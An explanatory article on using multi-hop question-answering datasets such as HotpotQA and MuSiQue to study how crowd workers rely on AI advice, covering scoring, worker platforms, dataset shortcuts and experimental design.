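# Multi-hop question answering as a test of human-AI collaboration: how crowd workers perform with and without a model's help

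## Multi-hop questions, crowd workers and AI advice

Answering a multi-hop question requires combining facts from two or more passages. Computer scientists collected large sets of these questions to test question-answering programs. Researchers have since given them to people as well, usually crowd workers, whom they recruit and pay through an online platform to do short tasks. Only some of the workers get help from an AI model, and comparing them with the rest shows when people rely on the model, when they should, and what difference its help makes.

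A member of the rock band Mother Love Bone died shortly before its album *Apple* came out. Which band had he been in before? According to the Wikipedia paragraph on Mother Love Bone, its frontman, Andrew Wood, died only days before the planned release. The answer, Malfunkshun, is in a paragraph about a different album, *Return to Olympus*, which was the only record by that band and had Wood as lead singer. Wood's name is not in the question, so the reader has to find it in one paragraph and carry it over to the other. Researchers call a linking name like this a bridge entity.

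A single-hop question needs only one passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages, including "What causes precipitation to fall?" To answer it, the reader only has to find the sentence in the passage about precipitation falling under gravity.

### Where the questions come from

The Mother Love Bone question comes from HotpotQA, a collection of 112,779 questions that Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) describe in *HOTPOTQA*. They first gave crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but most sets didn't allow a sensible multi-hop question. So they turned to Wikipedia's links. If the opening paragraph of one article links to a second article, the subject of the second can usually serve as the bridge. The researchers chose by hand which kinds of article could supply the bridge. Countries were a poor choice because so many unrelated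 articles link to them, and highly technical subjects such as the IPv4 internet protocol were too hard for workers to write about. A worker then saw the two opening paragraphs and wrote a question that needed both.

About a quarter of the time, the worker instead had to write a question comparing two things from the same list, such as two basketball players or two bands. It is easy to write one that looks like a comparison but needs only one article. For example, anyone who has read the Iron Maiden article can say which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC is from the UK without opening the other. To say whether the two bands come from the same country, the reader needs both articles.

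After writing a question, the worker marked its supporting facts, meaning the sentences needed to reach the answer. For the Mother Love Bone question, these were five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs.

HotpotQA has two versions. In the "distractor" version, the reader gets two relevant paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones in random order. A search program picked the irrelevant ones because their wording resembles the question. In the "full wiki" version, a program has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The distractor version is more practical for experiments with people because a worker can read ten paragraphs in a few minutes.

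The questions in HotpotQA's test sets are the ones that Yang and colleagues' program could not answer with confidence, so "hard" means hard for a 2018 program. In a sample of 100 test and development questions, about 6% were not multi-hop because they needed only one of the two paragraphs.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions. Whereas HotpotQA relied on crowd workers to write its questions, this dataset used software to fill templates with facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The wording is sometimes stilted. Along with the supporting sentences, the dataset stores the chain of facts that leads to each answer. For a question about the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, the chain is that his father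 was the 6th Earl, whose father was the 5th. Some questions require combining four paragraphs, such as whether the directors of two films come from the same country.

StrategyQA is much smaller, with 2,780 questions, all of them yes/no. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) named their paper on it after one of the questions, *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* To answer it, the reader has to work out that dates matter, then find out when Aristotle lived and when the laptop appeared, and compare them. If the question had been whether Aristotle was alive when the laptop was invented, the steps would have been in the wording, as they usually are in HotpotQA. Geva and colleagues got questions with unstated steps by giving workers a single term, such as "silk", instead of paragraphs, and discarding questions that a panel of language models could answer too easily. In experiments, a worker who guesses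 at random on StrategyQA gets about half the questions right, whereas a random guess at the name of a band is almost never right.

### Scoring an answer

Yes/no questions are easy to score, but most HotpotQA answers are short phrases from a paragraph, and two people can give the same answer in different words. Yang and colleagues adopted two measures from SQuAD, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". One of them, exact match, is 1 if the given answer and the correct one are otherwise identical, and 0 if they aren't.

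Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, on a scale from 0 to 1. (A token here is simply a word.) *BOS Summary* (2026) sets out the usual formulas. Precision, $P$, is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the given answer. Recall, $R$, is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the correct answer. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and the score is 0 if the two answers have no word in common. When a question has several acceptable answers, the scorer uses whichever gives the highest score.

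Rajpurkar and colleagues mention the answers "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the longer one is correct and a worker types the shorter one. The clean-up drops "the", which leaves four words in the correct answer and two in the worker's. Both of the worker's words appear in the correct answer, so $P = 2/2 = 1$ and $R = 2/4 = 0.5$. That gives $F_1 = (2 \times 1 \times 0.5)/1.5$, or about 0.67. Exact match is 0, though most readers would accept the answer. Such differences are common. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against those of others, the average was 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of the mismatches were over inessential words.

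On multi-hop questions, F1 can give a wrong answer a high score. In the earlier question about the grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter, someone who stops after the first hop will answer with the father, "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter". The correct answer is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter". Each has six words and they share five, so the F1 is 0.83, well above the score for "monsoon trough", even though this answer names the wrong man. An F1 gain of a few points in an experiment with people could therefore come partly from tidier phrasing, particularly if the workers were copying an AI's wording, so exact match or plain accuracy is worth checking as well.

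### Crowd workers

Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known crowd platform for most of the period when researchers ran these experiments, and workers there wrote the questions for both HotpotQA and StrategyQA. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reports that it launched in 2005 and had more than 500,000 workers at its peak, typically earning a few cents per task. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), it shut permanently on September 30, 2026, so nobody can now repeat the older experiments with the same pool of workers.

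A researcher posted a task with a price, and any eligible worker could take it. Amazon released the payment once the researcher approved the work, or automatically after a set time, and the researcher could add a bonus for high-quality work. Eligibility depended mainly on a worker's record. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* lists filters for the number of tasks completed, the share of past work that researchers had approved, and location, plus a "Masters" badge for people who had performed well over thousands of tasks. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted workers in the United States or Canada who had completed at least 1,000 tasks and had a 97% acceptance rate, and paid them $9 an hour. Geva and colleagues added their own qualification tests and read several of each candidate's examples before admitting anyone.

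Prolific, a London company founded in 2014, is built for research. People mostly hear of it by word of mouth or on social media, and sign up by answering many questions about themselves. Researchers filter participants by those answers, but participants don't know which answers will matter for which study. Prolific reports in its *Methodological Justification Pack* that 13% of people on the waiting list get an invitation and 55% of those pass the entry checks, which include a live video selfie matched to an identity document, so roughly 7% of applicants get in. Participants who collect too many rejections lose their place. A Prolific sample is therefore quite far from a random sample of internet users, and the selection favours people who are careful at this kind of work.

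Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends at least £9 or $12. Researchers convert the hourly rate into a fixed reward using an estimate of how long the study takes, and everyone who finishes gets that amount, however long they took. In a study of AI advice, a worker who accepts every suggestion without opening the paragraphs therefore earns the same reward in less time. Researchers can counter this incentive with a bonus for correct answers, which must be paid on top of the minimum rate.

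Researchers can also use attention checks to catch participants who aren't reading. A check can be either an instruction to pick a particular option, such as "Strongly disagree", or an absurd statement that participants fail by agreeing with, such as that they swim across the Atlantic to get to work every day. Under the rules in Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?*, researchers can refuse to pay a participant who fails one attention check, or at least two if the study takes five minutes or longer. Comprehension checks, by contrast, come at the start and test whether participants have understood the instructions. A participant who fails twice has to leave the study, but the researcher can't record that as a rejection.

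Passing an attention check is weak evidence of effort. It shows that a worker read that item, but the same worker could still accept the AI's answer to another question without spending the five minutes needed to check it. Prolific also warns of evidence that attention checks change how people behave in the rest of a study. In this setting, a worker who has just noticed one might become more suspicious of the AI.

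### What kind of help, and what counts as relying on it

"With AI help" covers several arrangements. In the simplest, the worker sees the question and gets only an answer from the AI, such as "Malfunkshun". They can compare it with their own answer or look for it in the paragraphs, but they can't see how the AI reached it.

The experimenter can also show grounds for the AI's answer. With HotpotQA, the obvious way is to highlight the supporting facts. A worker who sees the sentence on Wood's death next to the one on Malfunkshun's singer can check both hops quickly. In other studies, participants see an explanation written by the AI or its confidence score, but neither guarantees that the answer is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia matches in which experienced players teamed up with AI systems. One question asked for the element midway between boron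 and fluorine in the periodic table, and the players said nitrogen. One AI teammate then suggested carbon with 93% confidence, and its explanation used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong. The other suggested nitrogen with 87% confidence, and the players kept their correct answer.

A person may instead have to hand the question over without seeing the AI's answer, which is called deferring, or delegation in Gor and colleagues' terms. In another phase of their matches, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer on its own unless the team had muted it beforehand. After the opening words of a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one AI buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team promptly asked to mute the AI. Without an answer to inspect, people who defer have to rely on their mental model of the AI, meaning their beliefs about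 where it is right and where it errs.

Reliance means acting on the AI's answer, whether by accepting it or by letting the AI answer, whereas trust is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that the two can differ, since a person may have little trust in a system and still have to use it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

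Over-reliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. For example, the AI names the 6th Earl of Exeter as the 7th Earl's grandfather, and the worker accepts this. Under-reliance is rejecting the AI's answer when it is right, as when the AI correctly names the 5th Earl but a worker who stopped at the 7th Earl's father overrules it. A worker who reached the 5th Earl alone and then saw the AI agree shows neither, because the final answer would have been the same without the AI.

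The definitions are harder to apply when people can defer to the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) extends over-reliance to handing work to a system when doing so is "undesirable", which is open to interpretation. Handing over a question is clearly harmful if the AI gets it wrong and the person would have got it right. If both would have got it wrong, the person has relied on a wrong answer but lost nothing by it. Similarly, keeping a question that the AI would have answered correctly does harm only if the person then gets it wrong.

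## Why multi-hop questions suit the study of reliance, and where they fall short

There are six arguments for using multi-hop questions to study reliance on AI. Each question has a correct answer to check against. Experimenters can control what a person sees, and they can study each reasoning step separately. Reading takes effort, so people have a reason to use the AI. Lay people can do the task without training. The questions also span many topics, so a person and an AI can be strong on different ones. Most of these arguments hold up reasonably well, but the one about different strengths is shaky.

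### Testing the six claims

An experimenter can't call something over-reliance without knowing that the AI was wrong. Most of HotpotQA's answers are sound. Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers answer 1,000 of the questions, and the question writers' own answers scored 91.4 F1 against the new ones. The researchers judged about 2% of a smaller sample unanswerable. 2WikiMultiHopQA is less reliable. When Ho and colleagues checked 100 of its questions by hand, they found eight in which the Wikipedia text didn't support the Wikidata fact. For example, Wikidata might list Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's husband, while the matching sentence mentions only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. In *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Su, Cardie and Healey (2025) gave workers six questions from this dataset and dropped one because the answer, Austria, wasn't in the paragraphs. If they had kept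 it, a worker who sensibly rejected an AI's unsupported "Austria" would have counted as under-reliant. Experiments use few questions, so researchers can check them all beforehand.

Researchers can easily control what people see because the facts are in separate paragraphs. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, give the example of a question about which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The AI answers Alicia Vikander. The paragraph about the film doesn't give her nationality, so a person who sees only that paragraph can't tell that the answer is wrong unless they already know she is Swedish. In their experiment, they hid this kind of background from some participants. They also used only questions on which the AI's answer stayed the same with or without the extra paragraph, so any difference between the groups came from what the people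 had read.

Su and colleagues studied the steps separately by giving 40 Prolific workers tasks such as splitting a question into simpler ones or combining facts they had been given. Separating the steps is easiest with 2WikiMultiHopQA, which stores the chain of facts for each question. HotpotQA doesn't, so Tang, Ng and Tung used a program to generate the sub-questions for *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (2020). They found that several question-answering models got many sub-questions wrong even though they had answered the full question correctly. So a person who works through both hops checks the AI's answer, but not necessarily how the AI reached it.

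Su and colleagues report that workers took an average of 97 seconds to answer a multi-hop question from its paragraphs, which is about 32 cents' worth of time at the study's pay rate of $12 an hour. A worker saves most of that time by accepting the AI's answer without checking it. If the AI is usually right, it is hard to tell whether this is laziness or a sensible use of time.

Lay people do fairly well on multi-hop questions. Su and colleagues' workers got 80% right after seeing brief instructions and a worked example. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) introduced a newer dataset of that name and had the same workers answer 125 questions from each of three datasets. They scored 84.5 F1 on HotpotQA, 83.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 78.0 on MuSiQue. However, these workers were selected, as only seven of the 15 candidates had passed the qualifying round. Goyal and colleagues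 favour using lay people because they already put factual questions to search engines and chatbots, which makes them real users of such systems.

HotpotQA covers a wide range of topics, as Yang and colleagues drew on 591 categories of Wikipedia article. 2WikiMultiHopQA is narrower, and nearly a third of its answers are yes or no. But a wide range of topics doesn't guarantee that people and AI will have different strengths. With the paragraphs on the screen, someone who has never heard of Mother Love Bone can still find the answer, Malfunkshun, so careful reading matters more than knowing about rock bands. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) did find different strengths on FACTS Search, a set of factual questions. People did well on single-hop questions that they could search for directly, and the AI handled multi-hop reasoning well.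 Because these strengths depended on the number of hops, an experiment that uses only multi-hop questions may not show this difference.

### Other tasks

Researchers also study reliance by having people solve mazes, judge whether reviews are positive or negative, spot fake hotel reviews, and answer questions from the US law-school admission test. Each of these tasks has some of the same advantages as multi-hop questions.

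| | Multi-hop questions | Mazes | Sentiment | Deception detection | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer | Yes, apart from some faulty items | Yes | Mostly, though some reviews are mixed | Only if researchers know who wrote the review | Yes |
| Control of what people see | Hide or highlight paragraphs | Change the size or layout | Highlight words | Highlight words | Limited, since each question needs its whole text |
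| Separate steps | Yes | Many, but all alike | Few | No obvious ones | Yes, but usually unmarked |
| Effort | A minute or two | Easy to adjust | Low | Low, and more effort may not help | High |
| Lay people can do it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely better than guessing | With difficulty |
| Range of topics | Wide | None | Moderate | Narrow | Wide |

Mazes are the closest alternative to multi-hop questions. An experimenter can make the AI's answer harder to check by drawing a bigger maze, but a maze has no subject matter and no source to hide. Deception detection has a more serious problem. In their survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) report that people performed close to random guessing in some of these studies. A person who can't tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI, so the experiment measures their general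 willingness to trust it more than their ability to spot its mistakes.

Lai and colleagues, however, would not choose question answering. They separate tasks in which an AI imitates something people already do well from tasks, such as predicting who will reoffend, in which it can discover patterns that people miss. They put question answering among the imitation tasks, where people have less to gain from help and any improvement may only mean that crowd workers make fewer careless mistakes. The point about carelessness is sound and applies to any experiment in which the unaided workers are skimming. But the scores of recent models contradict the assumption that people set the upper limit on performance.

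### Skipping a hop

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects. The reader is meant to use the paragraph on the reserve to identify the animal as the bonobo, then find its old name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in the paragraph on bonobos. But as Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, only one of the ten paragraphs supplied is about an animal, so a reader can go straight to it without finding out what the reserve protects.

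To find out how often such shortcuts work, Min and colleagues built a program that couldn't combine paragraphs. It read each paragraph separately, proposed an answer, and scored how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer, then kept the answer with the lowest score. The program scored 67 F1, when the best multi-hop programs scored just under 70. Even when the researchers cut each question to five words, starting from "what", "who" or a similar word, it scored 52 F1.

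People can take the same shortcuts. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on 200 bridge questions with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 without one of the two paragraphs supposedly needed. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, and only 27 required both hops. In 35, including some much like the bonobo question, the irrelevant paragraphs were too easy to rule out. Another 26 contained more information than the reader needed. One asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the reader doesn't need the shipbuilding clue. Eight were plain single-hop questions, and four had faulty answers. Yang and colleagues estimated that only 6% of questions were single-hop, probably because they didn't count questions that a reader can answer by elimination.

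Matching words is another shortcut. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, discuss a question that asks which city is home to the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. One sentence says the Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi, and it shares so many words with the question that a program can pick it without working out how the family and the company are connected. Their program scored each sentence separately and still found one containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5% for a random pick. They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with nine randomly chosen wrong options, and a program that never saw the paragraphs answered 68% of the questions correctly. This result is a reason to be wary of using multiple choice to avoid scoring typed answers.

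*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) estimated that only 18 of one large model's 72 F1 points on HotpotQA came from combining facts.

Shortcuts matter most for reliance research when the experimenter hides a paragraph. A participant who agrees with the AI without seeing the second paragraph looks too trusting, but may have ruled out every other answer. Some comparison questions are safer, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. Min and colleagues' program did little better than chance on those. When they replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with ones that fooled the program, its score fell from 67 to 47, but retraining it on similar paragraphs brought the score back up to 60.

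MuSiQue addresses the problem when the questions are written. One example is a HotpotQA question about the satirical novel for which the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. A reader can answer it without identifying the author, Kurt Vonnegut, because the paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel. Trivedi and colleagues wanted questions whose paragraphs mention several people, each best known for a novel, so that the reader has to identify the right author first.

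They started with single-hop questions from existing datasets and paired them when the answer to one appeared in the wording of another. Then they deleted this linking answer from the second question and gave that question to a trained program, along with ten paragraphs. If the program could still answer, the link wasn't needed, so they discarded the pair. Only 26.5% of the questions passed this test. Crowd workers combined the surviving questions into about 25,000 new ones with two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs.

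The filter matters more as questions get longer. Suppose a program gets each hop right with probability $p$, and can answer the last hop without the others with probability $r$. If the hops are independent, working through all $k$ succeeds with probability at most $p^k$, which shrinks as $k$ grows, while $r$ stays the same. With $p = 0.9$ and four hops, $p^4$ is about 0.66, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time succeeds more often than working through every hop. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted questions for which $r < p^k$.

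The filtering worked fairly well. A program that could use only one paragraph scored 32.0 F1 on MuSiQue, compared with 64.8 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The workers' scores fell much less, so MuSiQue is the better choice for an experiment that depends on hiding a paragraph. A second version pairs each question with a copy that lacks a necessary fact, which researchers could use to test whether people notice that an AI's answer has no support. The drawbacks are that people have twice as many paragraphs to read and that some questions are very contrived, such as when the establishment that gave McDonaldization its name first opened in the country where Horndean is located.

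### Answers the model already knows

HotpotQA has been public since 2018. The training data of a current model very likely includes the Wikipedia articles behind HotpotQA's questions, and may include the questions and answers too. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes several ways test questions get into training data. Test writers may have taken them from the web, other tests and quizzes may reuse them, or blogs and papers may quote them as examples. In a large majority of the contaminated cases it identified, the training text contained both the question and the answer word for word.

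One precaution is to ask models the questions without the documents. *RECON* (2026), a test of how well AI agents combine information from long documents, did this with three models and removed the 190 of 1,604 questions (11.8%) that at least two of them answered correctly. Trivedi and colleagues had earlier trained a program on questions alone, and it scored 19.6 F1 on HotpotQA, 27.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.6 on MuSiQue. Guessing accounts for part of these scores, especially on yes/no questions, but a current model has far more factual knowledge than a 2021 program and would probably score much higher.

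A person who accepts a correct answer isn't over-relying on the AI, even if the AI memorised it. But memorised answers make a study's results harder to generalise. Participants who see an AI do well on questions it has memorised may learn to accept its answers, and that habit would be over-reliance when the AI reads a company's private files. Memorised answers also make explanations harder to interpret, since the AI may not have used the sentences highlighted for the worker. Researchers can avoid both problems with a simulated AI, because they decide in advance which of its answers are right.

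### Nothing at stake

Multi-hop questions usually have low stakes, since nobody is harmed if a worker gets the name of a band wrong. Lai and colleagues warn that low-stakes tasks may be unsuitable for studying trust, which requires people to be vulnerable to the AI's mistakes, and that findings on reliance may not carry over to high-risk decisions. A bonus for correct answers raises the stakes, but usually only slightly.

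I think the type of answer matters at least as much.

A HotpotQA answer is usually a phrase in one of the paragraphs, and careful readers can be sure they have found it. A doctor often has to decide on inconclusive evidence, and a judge may never learn whether a verdict was right. Experiments with multi-hop questions are therefore good evidence on whether people check an answer when they can, but much weaker evidence on how they weigh advice they can't check.

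### When the model outscores the worker

Yang and colleagues' program scored 59 F1 on HotpotQA in 2018, far below the workers. By 2021, a program that Trivedi and colleagues trained on all of 2WikiMultiHopQA's training questions scored 87.7, while their workers scored 83.2 on a smaller sample. On MuSiQue, their best program scored about 50 and the workers scored 78.

Small models can still do poorly on MuSiQue. In *To Isolate or to Score?* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.3 F1 on 100 of its questions, and 39.6 when several AI agents first filtered the paragraphs. These scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do, and Xu and colleagues' results on FACTS Search are more informative. GPT-5-mini answered 86.7% of those questions correctly, compared with 58.5% for individual Prolific workers and 69.4% for a majority vote among them. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so the gap between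 workers and the best current models is probably wider.

Harder questions leave the AI more room for error, but a lay person can no longer answer them alone. The questions in *MoNaCo* (2025), for example, require information from dozens of documents, and no crowd worker could answer one in a couple of minutes. *MoNaCo* therefore had workers answer only the intermediate steps and used a computer program to combine the results.

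Once the AI is clearly better, a person adds to the score mainly by catching its mistakes. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and $w$ the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. The person improves on the AI alone only if

$$(1-a)\,c > a\,w$$

To match the accuracy of Goyal and colleagues' AI, which was right about 76% of the time, a worker needed a $c$ a little over three times $w$. With GPT-5-mini, which is right 86.7% of the time, $c$ has to be about 6.5 times $w$, so a worker who spoils 5% of the right answers ($w$) must correct about a third of the wrong ones ($c$) to match the model.

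Xu and colleagues' results suggest how difficult it is to improve on an AI's accuracy by choosing between its answers and people's. Across eight sets of questions on various subjects, the AI alone got 68.9% right, and the best method of choosing between its answer and the workers' majority answer got 69.3%. The study was too small to establish that the difference was real. The workers were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying those questions because it was similar for right and wrong answers. When Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could have been chance.

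A very accurate AI also makes too few mistakes to study. Xu and colleagues excluded a ninth set, the short factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, from their tests of combined performance because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right. At that rate, a participant answering ten questions per session would see an AI error in about one session out of six. Goyal and colleagues showed each participant seven correct answers and three wrong ones, which roughly matched their AI's real accuracy. With a current model, the same mix would overstate how often the AI fails and could teach participants to trust it too little.

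## How to measure what AI assistance changes

Suppose workers who see an AI's answers to multi-hop questions get 76% right, and workers who also see the supporting facts highlighted get 79%. The highlights seem to help, but these figures don't show whether workers do better with the AI than without it. If similar workers would have got 82% right with the paragraphs alone, both kinds of assistance lowered accuracy.

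### What to compare with what

An experiment on AI help can measure performance in four conditions: the person alone (unaided), the AI alone, the person with the AI, and the person with the AI plus another aid, such as an explanation.

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | Whether the help improved the person's performance |
| Person with AI against AI alone | Whether the person improved on the AI |
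| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | Whether there is complementary performance |
| Person with AI and an added aid against person with AI | Whether the aid adds anything to the AI's answer |

A study needs an unaided condition to show that help improved performance. Using another study's unaided score is risky. Su and colleagues' unaided workers answered only a handful of questions, and a different handful could easily have given a score ten points higher or lower. Researchers also have to measure the AI's accuracy on the questions in the experiment, since its accuracy on thousands of test questions may not hold for the 20 that participants see.

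People and AI achieve complementary performance when they are more accurate together than either is alone, so an improvement over the person alone isn't enough to show it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On photographs of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. The AI helped people in both tasks, but if accuracy was all that mattered, it would have been better to let the AI judge the hotel reviews alone. When the law or safety requires a person to make the decision, the comparison with the person alone is the useful one.

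For several years, researchers reported that AI explanations improved people's decisions but said little about how well the AI did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight such results and found that the AI alone would have done better than people with its help in every case. In one, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 on their own and $232,000 with the AI, while the AI alone was off by $200,000.

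Bansal and colleagues had 1,626 participants judge beer and book reviews or answer law-school admission questions. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, leaving room for each to correct the other. In every condition, people with the AI were more accurate than either people alone or the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's confidence, because they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Without the confidence-only condition, the whole gain would probably have been attributed to the explanations.

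### Who answers what, and when

In a between-participant design, the experimenter randomly assigns each worker to answer either alone or with the AI, so nothing carries over from one condition to the other. But people differ a lot in how well they read, so the groups have to be large. Dropouts can also bias the comparison. If careless workers quit the unaided version because it is tedious, the workers who remain will make it look easier than it is.

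In a within-participant design, everyone answers questions both with and without the AI, so each person serves as their own comparison. The two conditions need different questions, because a worker who has already found the answer "Malfunkshun" will remember it. If the AI always comes second, practice will inflate its apparent benefit and fatigue will shrink it. Experimenters therefore vary the order and swap the sets of questions between workers. This evens out practice and fatigue, but it doesn't even out effects that carry over from one condition but not from the other. For example, a worker who has had the supporting facts highlighted ten times may have learned to look for a bridge entity, and will then do better than a novice when the highlights disappear.

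In most reliance studies, workers answer each question, see the AI's answer, and may then change their own. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer first and four showed the advice at once (some used both). When people answer first, researchers can see exactly which answers changed after the advice. However, a second look can improve an answer even without advice, and workers who know that help is coming may not try very hard the first time. Both would exaggerate the benefit of the AI. Anchoring can have the opposite effect, because people may be reluctant to drop an answer they have committed to. When people see the advice at once, they may instead anchor on the AI's answer and read the paragraphs only to confirm it. A control group that answers twice without AI would measure the effect of the second look, and a separate group that never expects help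 would give a fairer unaided score.

### How often the AI is wrong

A person judging an AI's answers can be correct by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $p$ the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and $q$ the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,p + (1-a)\,q$$

Someone who accepts everything has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, and so scores $a$.

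If the AI is right half the time, a person who accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones would score $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$, compared with 0.50 for accepting every answer. The table gives the results for more accurate AIs. Its last column assumes the person finds the correct answer only half the time after rejecting a wrong one.

| AI's accuracy | Accepting everything | Judging each answer | Final answer correct |
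|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.865 |

The person's judgement is equally good in every row. Yet an experimenter who made the AI wrong half the time would report that human checking improves accuracy, while one who made it wrong 5% of the time would report that checking reduces it. Checking the AI's answers is more accurate than always accepting them only when $a < q/(q + 1 - p)$, which for this person means when the AI is less than 80% accurate.

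The AI's error rate can also affect which of two aids looks better. Suppose an explanation makes the same person more trusting, so that $p$ rises to 0.95 and $q$ falls to 0.3. Their score drops from 0.65 to 0.625 if the AI is right half the time, but rises from 0.875 to about 0.918 if it is right 95% of the time. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found that the best form of help depended on the AI's accuracy. When the AI performed poorly, an "Analyzer", which supported people's decisions without directly recommending one, reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. When the AI performed well, a plain recommendation led to less under-reliance than the Analyzer did.

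Researchers should therefore report $p$ and $q$ separately, so that readers can work out the score for a different error rate. That score is only an estimate, because people who keep running into mistakes become more suspicious, which changes $p$ and $q$.

The last column matters for most multi-hop questions, because rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one only on yes/no questions. A worker who rejects the 6th Earl of Exeter still has to find the 5th. If $r$ is the share of these rejections after which the worker finds the correct answer, the final score is $ap + (1-a)qr$. With an AI that is 70% accurate and $r = 0.5$, the person who beat the AI as a judge (0.75) scores slightly below it on final answers (0.69).

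### Simulated AIs

Real models don't make mistakes at the rate or on the questions an experimenter would like, so researchers often use a simulated AI whose right and wrong answers they have fixed in advance. In a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, participants believe they are using a working system, but a hidden person or a script supplies its output. Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a simulated AI.

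The main advantage of a simulated AI is that the experimenter can separate the AI's mistakes from the difficulty of the questions. A real model tends to go wrong on hard questions, where people also struggle. If workers accept most of its wrong answers, they may be gullible, or they may just not know the answers themselves. With a simulated AI, the experimenter can show half the workers a right answer to a question and the other half a wrong one.

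The mistakes invented for a simulated AI may be unlike those of a real model. A worker can dismiss a random city offered as the name of a band without reading anything, whereas a model that stops after one hop gives an answer of the right kind, often with a true sentence to support it. Experimenters can copy such errors only if they know what errors current models make. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, the gain over people working alone was somewhat larger with simulated AIs than with real ones, though the margins of error overlap. Bansal and colleagues' approach is a reasonable compromise. For the review tasks, they used a real model's answers and controlled its error rate by choosing which reviews to include.

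### Counting reliance

Two researchers with the same record of what people did can disagree about how much over-reliance it contains. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three approaches to measuring it. Ten of the 22 studies took the "traditional" view, in which over-reliance means ending up with a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance means not ending up with a right one. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view, which excludes questions on which the person's first answer and the AI's were both right or both wrong. These studies measured only whether people kept their own right answers when the advice was wrong (relative self-reliance) and whether they switched from their own wrong answers when the advice was right (relative AI reliance). The remaining two took the "dominance" view and assessed whether the AI's influence did good or harm.

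The labels can be confusing. When a person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, this is called appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance in the appropriateness view, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view.

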